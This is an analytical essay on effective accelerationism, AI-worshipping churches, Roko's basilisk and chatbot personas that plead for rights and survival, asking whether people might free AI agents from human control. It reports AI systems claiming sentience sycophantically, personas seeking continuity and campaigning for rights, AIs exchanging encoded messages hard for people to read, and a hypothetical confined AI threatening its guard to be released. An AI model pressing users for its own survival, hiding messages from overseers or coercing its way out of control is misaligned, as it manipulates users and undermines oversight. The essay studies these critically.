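Verdon's own case, which he and a collaborator known as Bayeslord set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, starts with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter rearranges itself when energy flows through it. Verdon and Bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). In their account, living things do this and speed it up by copying themselves, and intelligence helps them find more resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many intelligent agents, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them.

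The word "exponentially" comes from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result in statistical physics:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

The left side compares the chance that a process takes in an amount of work W with the chance that the reversed process gives the same amount back. ΔF is the change in free energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If a process wastes a lot of work as heat, W is much larger than ΔF and the process is exponentially unlikely to run backwards. This is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. But which future is most likely also depends on how easily matter can get into each arrangement, so the theorem does not show that it is the one with the most waste heat. In the online discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter who uses thermodynamics at work could find no connection between the second law and a social mission,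 and advised the movement to call itself techno-optimism and leave the physics out.

Even if the physics were right, it would describe only a tendency. Verdon and Bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and help the process accelerate. Getting from "the universe tends towards growth" to "we should promote growth" requires the further premise that growth of this kind is good. A reader's comment under the post illustrates the gap with a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor is right about the facts, but they give him no reason to let her die.

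Philosophers call arguing without such a premise the naturalistic fallacy. According to a poster in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters tend to answer this charge by saying that it's pointless to fight the universe because you'll lose. That is a claim about what people can achieve, and it leaves open whether they should be pleased with the outcome.

Verdon himself gives a better answer by stating the premise openly. In December 2023 he told Lex Fridman that the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and he called this the core thesis (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). This commits no fallacy, but the premise now needs its own support. Verdon's reasons are that the process made us, and that life and consciousness are rare and precious. But the same process also made malaria and cancer, so anyone who values its results has to choose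 among them by some standard other than the process itself.

His other answer, "accelerate or die", is conditional. People who want their families, ideas or civilisation to last had better keep growing, he argues, because those who stand still lose out to those who don't. A civilisation without advanced technology also can't deflect an asteroid. Many people who care nothing for entropy would accept a version of this, but it gives a reason to accelerate only to someone who has already decided what should survive. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded in Berkeley in mid-2026, the physicist Steve Hsu raised the case of people who don't want humans to disappear even if something much better replaces them. Verdon said he understood the feeling and explained it as a product of evolution. He then asked such people to step outside the competition and see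 all life as the same precious state of matter. That amounts to a moral demand for impartiality, which is in tension with the appeal to self-interest, because a person who accelerates in order to survive has no reason to welcome a competitor that they won't survive.

Verdon also defends free energy as an objective measure of progress, and told Manifold that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. Energy use isn't more important than suffering just because it is easier to measure. Another commenter in the e/acc discussion describes how someone could come to believe that it is more important. People notice that growth usually accompanies things they like, start to use it as a measure of those things, and forget that it was only a measure. Then, when growth conflicts with love, friendship or survival, they choose growth.

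### Indifference to biology

Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material in which a mind runs, such as brain tissue or silicon. They contrast their position with transhumanism, which they think is too attached to the human form. Some in e/acc, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and expect that consciousness will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. They recommend working directly on technologies that bring this closer.

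Someone can have no allegiance to biology and still want every existing AI to have an owner. The statement means that being made of carbon gives a mind no special claim. It doesn't imply that today's AI systems have minds, or that a silicon mind should be under nobody's authority.

A less famous line a little further down matters more to whether AI should be freed. In it, Verdon and Bayeslord say readers needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences, ones with no inner experience, because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. Faggella's successionism gives believers a reason to check whether an AI is worthy before freeing it, but anyone who trusts competition to eliminate unconscious AIs can skip that check. Verdon and Bayeslord give little support for this trust beyond the idea that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence is large and complex enough.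 It is just as easy to imagine that experience uses energy without improving performance, in which case competition would remove it.

In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another online discussion, someone defends Verdon against the charge that he would accept an AI that murders everyone. The defender says that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that he doesn't expect such an outcome. On this reading, the real disagreement is about whether markets make AI safe.

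### Competition as a method of control

The preference for many competing AIs over central control rests partly on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. A simple version applies to AI systems of several types, where type i makes up a share p_i of the total and multiplies at a rate f_i. A type gains share when it multiplies faster than the average f̄:

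dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

It follows that the average rate of growth changes by

df̄/dt = Var(f)

If there is only one type of AI, the variance is zero and selection cannot operate. This is the mathematical basis for Verdon's complaint that regulators "kill variance". He and Bayeslord add that no central planner can gather enough information to steer an economy, and that a system with one controller fails completely if that controller becomes corrupt.

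But fitness in the theorem means only how fast something multiplies. Whether people benefit depends on what makes an AI multiply. Verdon suggested to Fridman that a neural network be thought of as alive while a service is running copies of it. In his account, people run the networks they find useful, so the market selects for usefulness to humans, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so that customers will avoid unreliable ones. When Fridman raised Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, Verdon replied that humans plus AI are a powerful combination that pure AI wouldn't necessarily drive out.

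Market selection and liability both depend on AI systems having owners. The market can select for usefulness only while people decide which systems to run and stop paying for bad ones. A self-funding agent that copies itself would multiply according to how well it earned money and avoided shutdown, and it could do that through fraud as easily as through useful work. If an agent's owner has abandoned it, anyone it harms can sue only the person who released it, if they can find that person. Verdon's case for trusting competition is therefore an argument against freeing agents, although he doesn't present it as one.

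Critics doubt that markets would be enough even if AI agents had owners. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that e/acc's "blind faith in markets" is more worrying than its faith in technology, and that the movement wants an eighteenth-century economic system to manage a twenty-first-century invention. Buyers are much worse at rejecting products that harm other people than products that harm themselves, and a freed agent would mostly harm people who never bought it. This weakens the defence a supporter of markets could offer, that buyers have rejected many harmful products.

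### Freedom for people and freedom for machines

Much e/acc rhetoric blurs two demands: that people should be free to build, own and share AI without asking a government or a large company, and that AI systems should be free from human control. Supporters of the first want more people to control AI, which is close to the opposite of the second.

Most of the movement's quotable statements are about people. Verdon calls for a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms, a phrase used in the headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In the 2026 interview he explained it as a right to computing power, so that no government could ban everyone else from having the necessary chips. He wants each person to have a personal AI "that they own and control" as an extension of themselves. Xenogothic quotes a tweet in which Garry Tan, a prominent supporter who describes himself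 as a moderate Democrat, says the movement wants "as much human abundance as possible". A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* thinks most supporters simply like new technology and see a ban on AI as no different from a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many of them are more openly interested in AI as humanity's successor, but neither commenter gives figures.

The statements on behalf of AI systems are fewer, and nearly all come from Verdon. In 2023 he told Fridman that free speech for language models would bring them freedom of thought, and asked why free speech should belong "to biological intelligences only". In 2026 he spoke of a morality that doesn't depend on substrate, and of bringing human culture into line with the "persistence of machines". He warned that if AIs came to want to persist, people who talked of unplugging them and bombing data centres would help cause a war between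 humans and machines. He also expects some machines to exist one day with no tie to humans, and says he is "at peace" with that.

None of these remarks is a call to give up an off switch. A chatbot can be free to say anything while running on its owner's servers, and a person can be at peace with a distant outcome without planning to cause it. Verdon also told Manifold that current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence" and compared them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. The models start up, do a bit of work and shut down. By his account, then, an off switch would frustrate little or no wish to survive. That could change if developers built agents with lasting memories and a drive to keep going.

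"Freedom of synthetic speech", a phrase from the same interview, could belong under either heading. Verdon's stated reason for it is that no central authority should decide what people can think, which makes it a right of users. A court might instead give the right to the AI, which would be a change of law in AI's favour, the third step on the scale of empowerment. Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* summarises a warning that if judges treated language models as protected speakers, they would have to apply a very demanding test to ordinary rules such as labels on synthetic content or limits on election deepfakes.

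Some of the most extreme statements of e/acc are jokes or second-hand. In an October 2022 tweet collected by Know Your Meme, a user called Daniel says an e/acc supporter at a party told him the point was to let the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy. Daniel was mocking the idea, and nobody else confirms the conversation. Verdon's own lines about building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us" are also hard to take literally. He told Fridman that people in the movement enjoy leaving others unsure whether it is serious, and told Manifold that he made Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" who would take the position furthest from the prevailing one. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary on his long argument with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, also distinguishes how Verdon debates from how he tweets. The tweets are therefore weak evidence of what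 he wants. But his followers saw far more of them than of his more careful arguments, and some may have taken the tweets at face value.

### Companies, money and politics

Supporters have mostly started companies and invested in them. Verdon left Google, moved in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics chips. He then founded Extropic, which designs chips that use the random motion of physical systems to run AI with much less energy. Extropic had raised $14.1 million by December 2023. Verdon has advised people to put their money into start-ups instead of charities, because a company can sustain itself and grow. Mother Jones quotes this advice alongside Andreessen's view that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", and notes that Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. All of this belongs to the second step on the scale, funding or building more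 capable AI. The founders and their investors keep control of what they build.

Effective accelerationists have aimed their political work at freeing developers. Verdon objected to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI because he thought it would bring open models under government control and make people register their chips. He described his hundred tweets a day as a "memetic war" to shift opinion, which he believed policy follows. This is still argument, the first step on the scale, since weaker regulation gives an AI system no rights against its owner. But it could help someone who released an agent, because a register of large chip clusters is one of the few tools that might let the authorities find the machines a runaway agent was using and cut off its computing power.

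Two cases come closer to empowering AI systems themselves. One is Andreessen's gift of bitcoin to the chatbot Truth Terminal, which belongs to the fourth step. The other is a bill from Argentina's president, Javier Milei, on companies run by AI, which belongs to the third.

### What publishing weights changes

Of the movement's causes, open weights bears most directly on freeing AI. Verdon wants open models to stay close behind the leading companies' models, so that no company or government can dominate the rest. He told Fridman that "every kid in their mom's basement" should have access. He fears that a few people will control a single AI and use it to manage what everyone else believes, and he thinks this is much more likely than an AI turning on humanity by itself.

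Publishing a model's weights does not free an agent, because whoever runs a copy can still shut it down. It spreads control from one owner to many, as Verdon intends. For an agent to be free, one of those owners would still have to set it up and then give up the means to stop it.

Publication does greatly increase the number of people who could do that. Suppose that each person with access to a model has an independent chance p of releasing an agent built on it. Among n such people, the chance that at least one does so is

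1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one in 100,000 chance of holding such a conviction and acting on it. If only 100 employees have access, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 0.1 per cent. If 100,000 people download the weights, it's about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the way people influence one another, but it shows how a very rare conviction can matter once enough people have the weights.

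Verdon would probably reply that the same spread of AI protects people. In 2026 he said that the remedy for harmful uses is a better AI to strengthen whatever the attacker targets, and he agreed when an interviewer summed this up as a good guy with a good AI. The reply has some force against a weak agent that a hobbyist has let loose, since defenders would have many more machines and much more money. It has less force where attack is easier than defence. Verdon and Leahy debated this in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, whose chapter list includes "open source F16 designs" and "offense vs defense". Verdon's remark that there will always be "a rebellious group somewhere" also counts against the reply. He meant that no government could enforce a ban on AI without policing every basement, but for the same reason nobody could make sure that every owner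 of an open model can still switch it off.

### The movement in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argued that e/acc subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative and presents the result as inevitable. Verdon would find the charge of authoritarianism odd, since he fears authoritarian control of AI above almost anything else. But someone who opposes dictatorship can still tell people they have no real choice, and Verdon does say that people lack the power to stop progress.

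Maréchal wrote in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026) that such beliefs about AI had moved well beyond the fringes of the tech industry. She argued that mainstream discussion treats their conclusions, such as that people can only adapt to AI, as settled but ignores the stranger ideas behind them. One of her examples is the promise of superintelligence in SpaceX's pitch to investors. Verdon had called that pitch "straight up e/acc gospel" a few months earlier. If Maréchal is right, e/acc's demand for speed spread without its indifference to biology.

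Verdon sounded more conciliatory in 2026. "We won, right? At least for now," he said of the fight against regulation, adding that the pendulum might be swinging back. He praised the Trump administration's AI policy but no longer wanted pure decentralisation, and he allowed that some light rules might make sense once people understand the technology better. He was speaking at a conference full of his opponents, where he had come to look for what he called a synthesis. When Hsu asked what he would tell a gifted young man frightened by talk of AI doom, Verdon suggested a job at a rocket company, an AI laboratory or a biotechnology firm, or perhaps going back to university to study biophysics.

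## Churches and movements that worship AI

Verdon left it unclear whether he was serious in his tweets about a "thermodynamic god", but others have worshipped AI more formally. In September 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped develop Google's self-driving cars, filed papers in California for a nonprofit religious corporation called Way of the Future, the first known organisation for the worship of AI. Dezeen, a design magazine, reported that the papers list him as its chief executive and president.

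### Way of the Future

Levandowski said the church's mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence", and to better society through understanding and worshipping it. The public learned of this only in September 2017, when *Wired* found the state filings and *Deus ex machina* (Solon, 2017) reported on them in the *Guardian*. Levandowski gave the American tax authorities a similar statement, which added that the AI would be "developed through computer hardware and software". The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein quotes that statement in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

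*Deus ex Machina*, a University of Chicago Divinity School essay on the church and its forerunners in science fiction, notes that "realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building a new one. The mention of hardware and software suggests building, as does Levandowski's 2017 statement to *Wired* that what "is going to be created" would effectively be a god. He asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

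By then he was in legal trouble. Uber had bought his self-driving truck company, Otto, in 2016, and fired him in May 2017 amid allegations that he had stolen trade secrets from Google to develop Otto's technology. In 2020 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but President Trump pardoned him the following January, before he had served any of it. The dispute was between companies that wanted to sell self-driving vehicles, and neither Solon nor Epstein connects the theft with his church, the best-known of the AI churches. The theft does look a little like the sixth step on the scale of empowerment, because he took technology from an AI developer without permission.

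Way of the Future dissolved at the end of 2020, according to records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down*. Levandowski gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The church had held about the same amount in 2017, though it would presumably have spent some of it on engineers or computers if it had been trying to build a god. Levandowski was rich enough to pay for these himself, but the church produced no known model or research programme and made no known grant to a laboratory.

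In November 2023, Anthony Levandowski announced that he was restarting his AI church. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* (2023) carries a Bloomberg report in which he says that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. He is the only source for that number. He still used religious language, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) quotes him as expecting AI to "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". But he described a new purpose for the church, which was to help people, such as those in rural America who worry about their jobs, understand AI and "shape the public discourse" about how developers should build it, giving them more say over AI.

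The church has shown little public sign of activity since then. In July 2026, the Swedish magazine article *Anden i maskinen* (Fokus, 2026) still listed Way of the Future among new movements that worship AI, but the listing doesn't show whether anybody meets. As far as the record shows, the church never got beyond the first step on the scale, argument, although it promised the second, building AI, in its founding papers.

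### Theta Noir and the transhumanist believers

Theta Noir began in 2020 as a music and performance art project. Its members look forward to the birth of a superintelligence called MENA, which they call the ARRIVAL. Theta Noir's *operating manual for the Birth of MENA* describes MENA as "soon-to-be-born", "self-coding" and a guide through the darkness. The manual is supposedly a gift from MENA, which is said to be already broadcasting messages from the future, and it teaches symbols, gestures, chants and rituals for tuning in to them. Only four of its twelve chapters have titles. The group also publishes essays, lectures and podcasts in honour of MENA under the name *Symbiote*.

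The manual mentions Theta Noir communities worldwide, but their membership size is unknown. In March 2023 *Vice* interviewed Mika, an artist from the group, in a report that the journalist Mathew Ingram reproduces on his website. Mika said the group had no big backers yet and hoped to attract donors who were making money from AI. It also planned to create physical spaces like churches or temples where members could celebrate the coming AI. Mika insisted the aim was to "project a positive future" and not to make money. None of these activities gives an AI system money, rights or independence. Donations would pay for temples and for spreading the message.

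Some religious believers fit AI into a faith they already have. Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity (the point at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding) are "the same thing". He contrasted himself with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who would say that God doesn't exist yet. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor and founding chair of the Christian Transhumanist Association, told Solon that AI could take part in Christ's redemptive purposes if people made sure it had Christian values. Both men believe God already exists, and they don't worship AI. Benek also has a reason to keep AI under human guidance, because people would have to instil those values.

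Fokus puts a third movement beside Way of the Future and Theta Noir, the Church of Molt, but that one arose among AI agents.

### Preparing the way for a god

At the second step on the scale, a person who expects a god made of software helps to bring it about. If the god will cure diseases and end poverty, more people die with every year of delay, and the obvious way to help is to fund or join the companies that are building more capable AI.

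It's much harder to use these beliefs as a reason to release an agent. Levandowski's god is a billion times smarter than the smartest person, and nobody would say that of any agent that could be released today. A copy running on rented servers and trying to pay its bills would do less to produce such a being than a laboratory with thousands of researchers and its own data centres. A god that powerful also wouldn't need rescuing. Theta Noir describes MENA as "self-coding", which suggests that it will write itself and that its followers have little to do but welcome it.

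Believers are most likely to draw a different conclusion if they think the god is already present in some existing system, perhaps in an early form. Theta Noir's idea that messages from the future are already arriving could encourage this belief, since someone might take a particular chatbot as the channel. Switching that system off would then look like killing an infant god. Such a person may also be less cautious than a successionist who follows Faggella and asks whether an AI is worthy before letting it decide anything, because someone who accepts that a system is divine has, in a sense, already answered that question. Not every worshipper would be so trusting, though. Older religions have worked hard to tell true gods and prophets from false ones, and a devotee of AI could do the same.

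### Winning its favour

Levandowski's church also had a political aim. On its website, it promised a "peaceful and respectful transition" to people and machines running the planet together. This suggests a bargain in which people who give up sole control gracefully can hope that the machines will treat them well. The website's wording is preserved in *Ex-Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, a forum post by a since-deleted user who copied it from a news site.

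This hope gives someone a reason to free an agent only if some AI gains power over that person, knows who helped it, cares, and counts the release of this agent as help. The last condition seems the weakest. A future superintelligence might have no connection with an agent built on today's models. It might even see a stray agent as a competitor for computing power, or as the cause of a disaster that set back its own creation. Levandowski's wording also counts against a secret release, because he describes a respectful change in who is in charge, with people still part of the arrangement.

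A commenter under the Slashdot report likened the revived church to "preemptive obedience", his translation of a German phrase. If the AI overlords keep humans alive at all, he wrote, there will be plenty of time to grovel later. A believer could reply that early loyalty counts for more, because it's easy to side with a ruler who has already won. But showing loyalty can take very little effort. The press release for *We Appreciate Power*, a 2018 song by the musician Grimes, joked that just listening to it would make future AI overlords less likely to delete your children. Someone who only wants to be on good terms with a future god has no obvious reason to commit a crime when a gesture that small might be enough.

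### Roko's basilisk

Fear might motivate people more than hope does. The best-known reason for fearing a future AI is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts you in danger. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* sets out the original version, which goes roughly like this.

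1. Humanity may one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.
2. Such an AI would want to have come into existence as early and as safely as possible, because that would save the most lives.
3. People in the past would have worked harder for this if they had expected the AI to punish them for not helping.
4. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing those who knew about the risks from advanced technology and didn't give all their spare income to reducing them.

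Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which says that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the cost is small. Suppose that helping the AI costs you c, that the AI will exist with probability p, that it would really carry out its threat with probability q, and that the punishment would do you harm H. Then someone who thought only of their own interests would help if

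p × q × H > c

If the punishment is a trillion times worse than helping, the argument favors helping whenever p × q is more than one in a trillion. So showing that the whole story is unlikely isn't enough to refute it.

The standard refutation is that q is zero or effectively zero. Once the AI exists, it has nothing to gain from punishing anyone for what they did earlier. Torture would use up resources without changing the past.

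Roko's answer to this depends on a puzzle in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard theory both players should defect, and they end up with $1 each. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do. The only possible results are then $10 each and $1 each, so cooperating looks better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed a theory that takes such links between decisions into account even when neither decision causes the other. Roko suggested that a similar link could connect a person today with a future AI. If you understood the AI's program well enough to predict that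 it would punish you, and it knew this, its willingness to punish would affect what you do now.

To be blackmailed by a future AI, you would need far more knowledge than anybody has. You would have to model the program of a machine that doesn't exist yet, in enough detail for your prediction to depend on what it will really do. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be. He added that an AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out, so you would need very strong evidence that it wasn't bluffing. You can also adopt a policy of ignoring such blackmail, so that threatening you achieves nothing. An AI that tortured people for giving too little to charity would also not be acting on humanity's better judgement, so the threat conflicts with the first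 step of the argument.

Another well-known problem with Pascal's wager also applies here. For every AI that might punish you for failing to help, one can imagine another that would punish you for helping, and nobody knows which is more likely. Ziz LaSota, associated with a small group known as the Zizians, had the opposite fear to Roko's, that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture LaSota for persisting in trying to save the world. *The New York Times* quoted LaSota's blog about this fear in 2025.

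*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, calls the usual reasons for dismissing the argument inconclusive. It also distinguishes whether an argument is sound from whether knowing about it predictably changes what people do. The second question matters more here, because a person could act out of fear of something impossible.

There is some evidence that people feared Roko's basilisk, but not much. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years, which made the idea famous and convinced outsiders that the forum's members believed it. Epstein calls the basilisk a larger and more influential community of belief than Way of the Future, but seems to confuse the number of people who have heard the story with the number who accept it. Commenters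 rejected the argument from the start, and Gwern, a long-standing member, reported that only a few took it very seriously.

Even someone who accepted Roko's argument would have little reason to release an agent. Roko's AI punishes people for not giving money to make advanced technology safer, so a believer would fund safety research, and the AI would object to their setting an uncontrolled agent loose. In popular retellings, including Epstein's, the AI instead demands that people work as hard as possible to bring it into existence. That would favour taking a job at an AI company or investing heavily in one. Roko concluded that nobody should ever build an AI that reasons like this.

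The threat would be directly relevant to release if a confined AI made it to its guard. The AI could threaten to create and torture thousands of simulated copies of the guard unless the guard lets it out, and add that the guard may already be one of the copies. Here the demand is specific, the AI exists, and it can see whether the guard obeys. But the guard can stop the AI from carrying out the threat by switching it off.

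### Religion, satire, art or publicity

Scholars and journalists disagree about what these groups are, and the answer affects how seriously to take the possibility that their members will act.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, in which people's commitments take a religious form although they don't think of them as religious. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* she describes a community that openly looks down on religion but returns to its stories of a powerful being that judges people on what they did before it came. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler distinguish this implicit religiosity from explicit religiosity, which includes Way of the Future. Singler also classifies Theta Noir as a new religious movement, although its website calls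 it a performance art project that creates "speculative counter-myths" about AI.

People who look for implicit religion find it nearly everywhere, including on both sides of the argument over AI. The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up belong to the same family, and says in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) that they "share most everything else". Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, has called his opponents an "apocalypse cult". If all these people are religious in some sense, the label is a poor guide to whether someone would free an AI agent, because many of them want tighter control of AI.

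People who sincerely worship AI won't necessarily act on its behalf. Many religions ask their followers to pray, wait and behave well, and a devotee who is certain that MENA is coming may feel no need to hurry it. A religious organisation is more capable of action if it has leaders whom members obey, regular contributions and tasks to hand out. Way of the Future had a leader and some money, but there is no sign that Levandowski ever asked the couple of thousand people he counted to do anything for an AI system.

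Some observers have suspected that Way of the Future was a parody or a way to avoid tax, and several Slashdot commenters called its revival a scam. The religion scholar Robert Geraci sees a broader commercial motive. Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that religious fantasies about AI made little money twenty years ago, but that company leaders now have "a financial incentive" to say that human-level AI is close. A founder who promotes a coming AI god for attention or money has little reason to commit a crime for it. The same can't be said with confidence of followers, who may sincerely believe in it.

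Satirists are probably the least likely to free an agent, because their joke depends on not believing. Artists are less predictable. Coyne (2026), in *AI nature cult*, writes that Theta Noir "plays with" the religious enthusiasm of well-known commentators on AI, which suggests some distance from it. But an artist could free an agent as a performance without worshipping it. The audience may also be less detached than the performers. In 2023 Theta Noir turned its story into a game with encrypted messages to decipher, and a player who joined for the puzzles might come to take MENA seriously.

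The closest parallel to Way of the Future, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School essay, is *The Machine Stops*, a 1909 story by E. M. Forster about people who live underground and depend on a machine for everything. They start to worship it, and the committee in charge makes the worship official and abolishes the breathing equipment that allows trips to the surface, but only because of "invincible pressure" from the citizens. Nobody releases the machine, which isn't conscious. A church with millions of members could weaken human control in a similar way, by persuading voters and officials to give it up. Chin and colleagues, who cite Way of the Future, worry about this gradual loss of control, but a church with a couple of thousand members at most is far from able to cause it.

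Many people who find a god in AI may not belong to any church. Singler writes in the Sea of Faith Network's *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* that every week people send her examples of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" they believe they have met in public chatbots. She compares this to the Barnum effect, the tendency to find personal meaning in statements that would fit almost anyone, as readers of horoscopes do. When Levandowski launched his church, he promised that this time people would be able to "talk to God, literally, and know that it's listening". Daniel Alm, who wrote the Fokus article, thinks this promise of an immediate reply distinguishes the new AI spirituality from older faith in a silent god. It also affects what a believer might do, because someone who worships a chatbot can ask it what it wants, while followers of MENA have to work that out for themselves.

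## AI systems that ask people for freedom

Since the spring of 2025, many users who asked a chatbot about itself have received a plea for recognition, rights or help to survive. The chatbot says it is conscious and complains that its memory vanishes at the end of each conversation. A user who believes the plea may feel obliged to act.

### How a chatbot comes to plead

A language model learns by predicting how human writing continues. That writing includes many stories about robots that become conscious, prisoners who beg for release and ghosts who don't want to fade, and a model can draw on them when a user asks about its inner life. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what it was like to be Claude. It replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". Gleick notes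 in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that the question alluded to a famous philosophy paper about what it is like to be a bat, which was no doubt in the training text. Dawkins then showed Claude a novel he was writing, and its response persuaded him that it was conscious, although it had never claimed to be.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. It was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply this within the next three messages if the user had just treated it as a person. These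 percentages can't be applied to ordinary users, since many of the 19 came from a support group. Another language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time in a sample of 560.

In the logs, the rest of a conversation tended to be over 50 per cent longer after a message in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Such claims may prolong conversations, long conversations may make the claims more likely, or both. The content of a conversation also matters. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) describes Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona much more than coding and writing tasks did.

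A persona that appears in one conversation normally doesn't carry over to the next unless the product remembers earlier chats or the user pastes in a description of it. One user in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into conversation after conversation. The chatbot called what followed "emergent behavior", though the persona carried over because the user kept pasting in the message.

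### The personas of 2025 and Spiralism

The best-known account of these personas is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) by Adele Lopez, a software engineer who read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found almost no such personas before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez thinks an update to the model on 27 March is a more likely cause than ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which users partly credited. OpenAI released that memory feature on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the surge.

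A typical user announced on Reddit that their AI had "awakened" and introduced it with a long manifesto. Posts about the user's earlier interests then faded out, and soon the AI was writing most of the account's posts. Users called the human and AI together a "dyad". Many of the AI personas wrote about "the Spiral", which seems to stand for AI unity, self-awareness and growth. Spiralism became the name for this loose set of ideas.

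CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that the persona went on to direct a project in about 30 per cent of cases. Some users posted prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved a description of their own persona so it could reappear later, perhaps on another company's model. Others set up forums and websites, or published manifestos, often meant for the training data of future models. Many campaigned for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" posted to Reddit lists rights to existence, autonomy, non-servitude, sanctuary, and memory and continuity.

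A few personas produced plans for a successor to present civilisation, and Lopez found the plans very silly. In one exchange, two users copied messages between their AIs in an encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and found a doctrine of "engaged nonviolence" that prohibited lethal force but listed attempted erasure of memory as one of the grounds for action. A later message set a publicity schedule of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week.

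None of the kinds of project that Lopez lists frees an agent. Posting and campaigning are forms of argument, the first step on the scale of empowerment, and the demands for rights aim at the third step, a change in the law. Even saving a persona, which looks more like a rescue, preserves only a text description, and moving it from GPT-4o to Claude transfers a character from one company's servers to another's. Some people have taken greater risks for a chatbot they believed to be captive, but they are a small minority of those who received such pleas.

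The campaign with the clearest result was for GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model on 7 August 2025. After users protested, the company brought it back within days, but only on its own servers and under its own control. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire the model again in February 2026, podcast hosts interviewing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they were getting thousands of messages about it. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

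### How much is known about the personas

By September 2025 Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit, and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in total. TechRepublic reports her later estimate as about 10,000. Nobody has checked these figures against a proper sample. Lopez admitted she was not very organised in collecting data, and she found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear how much the user did to bring out the persona. People who post about their AI are also easier to find than people who don't.

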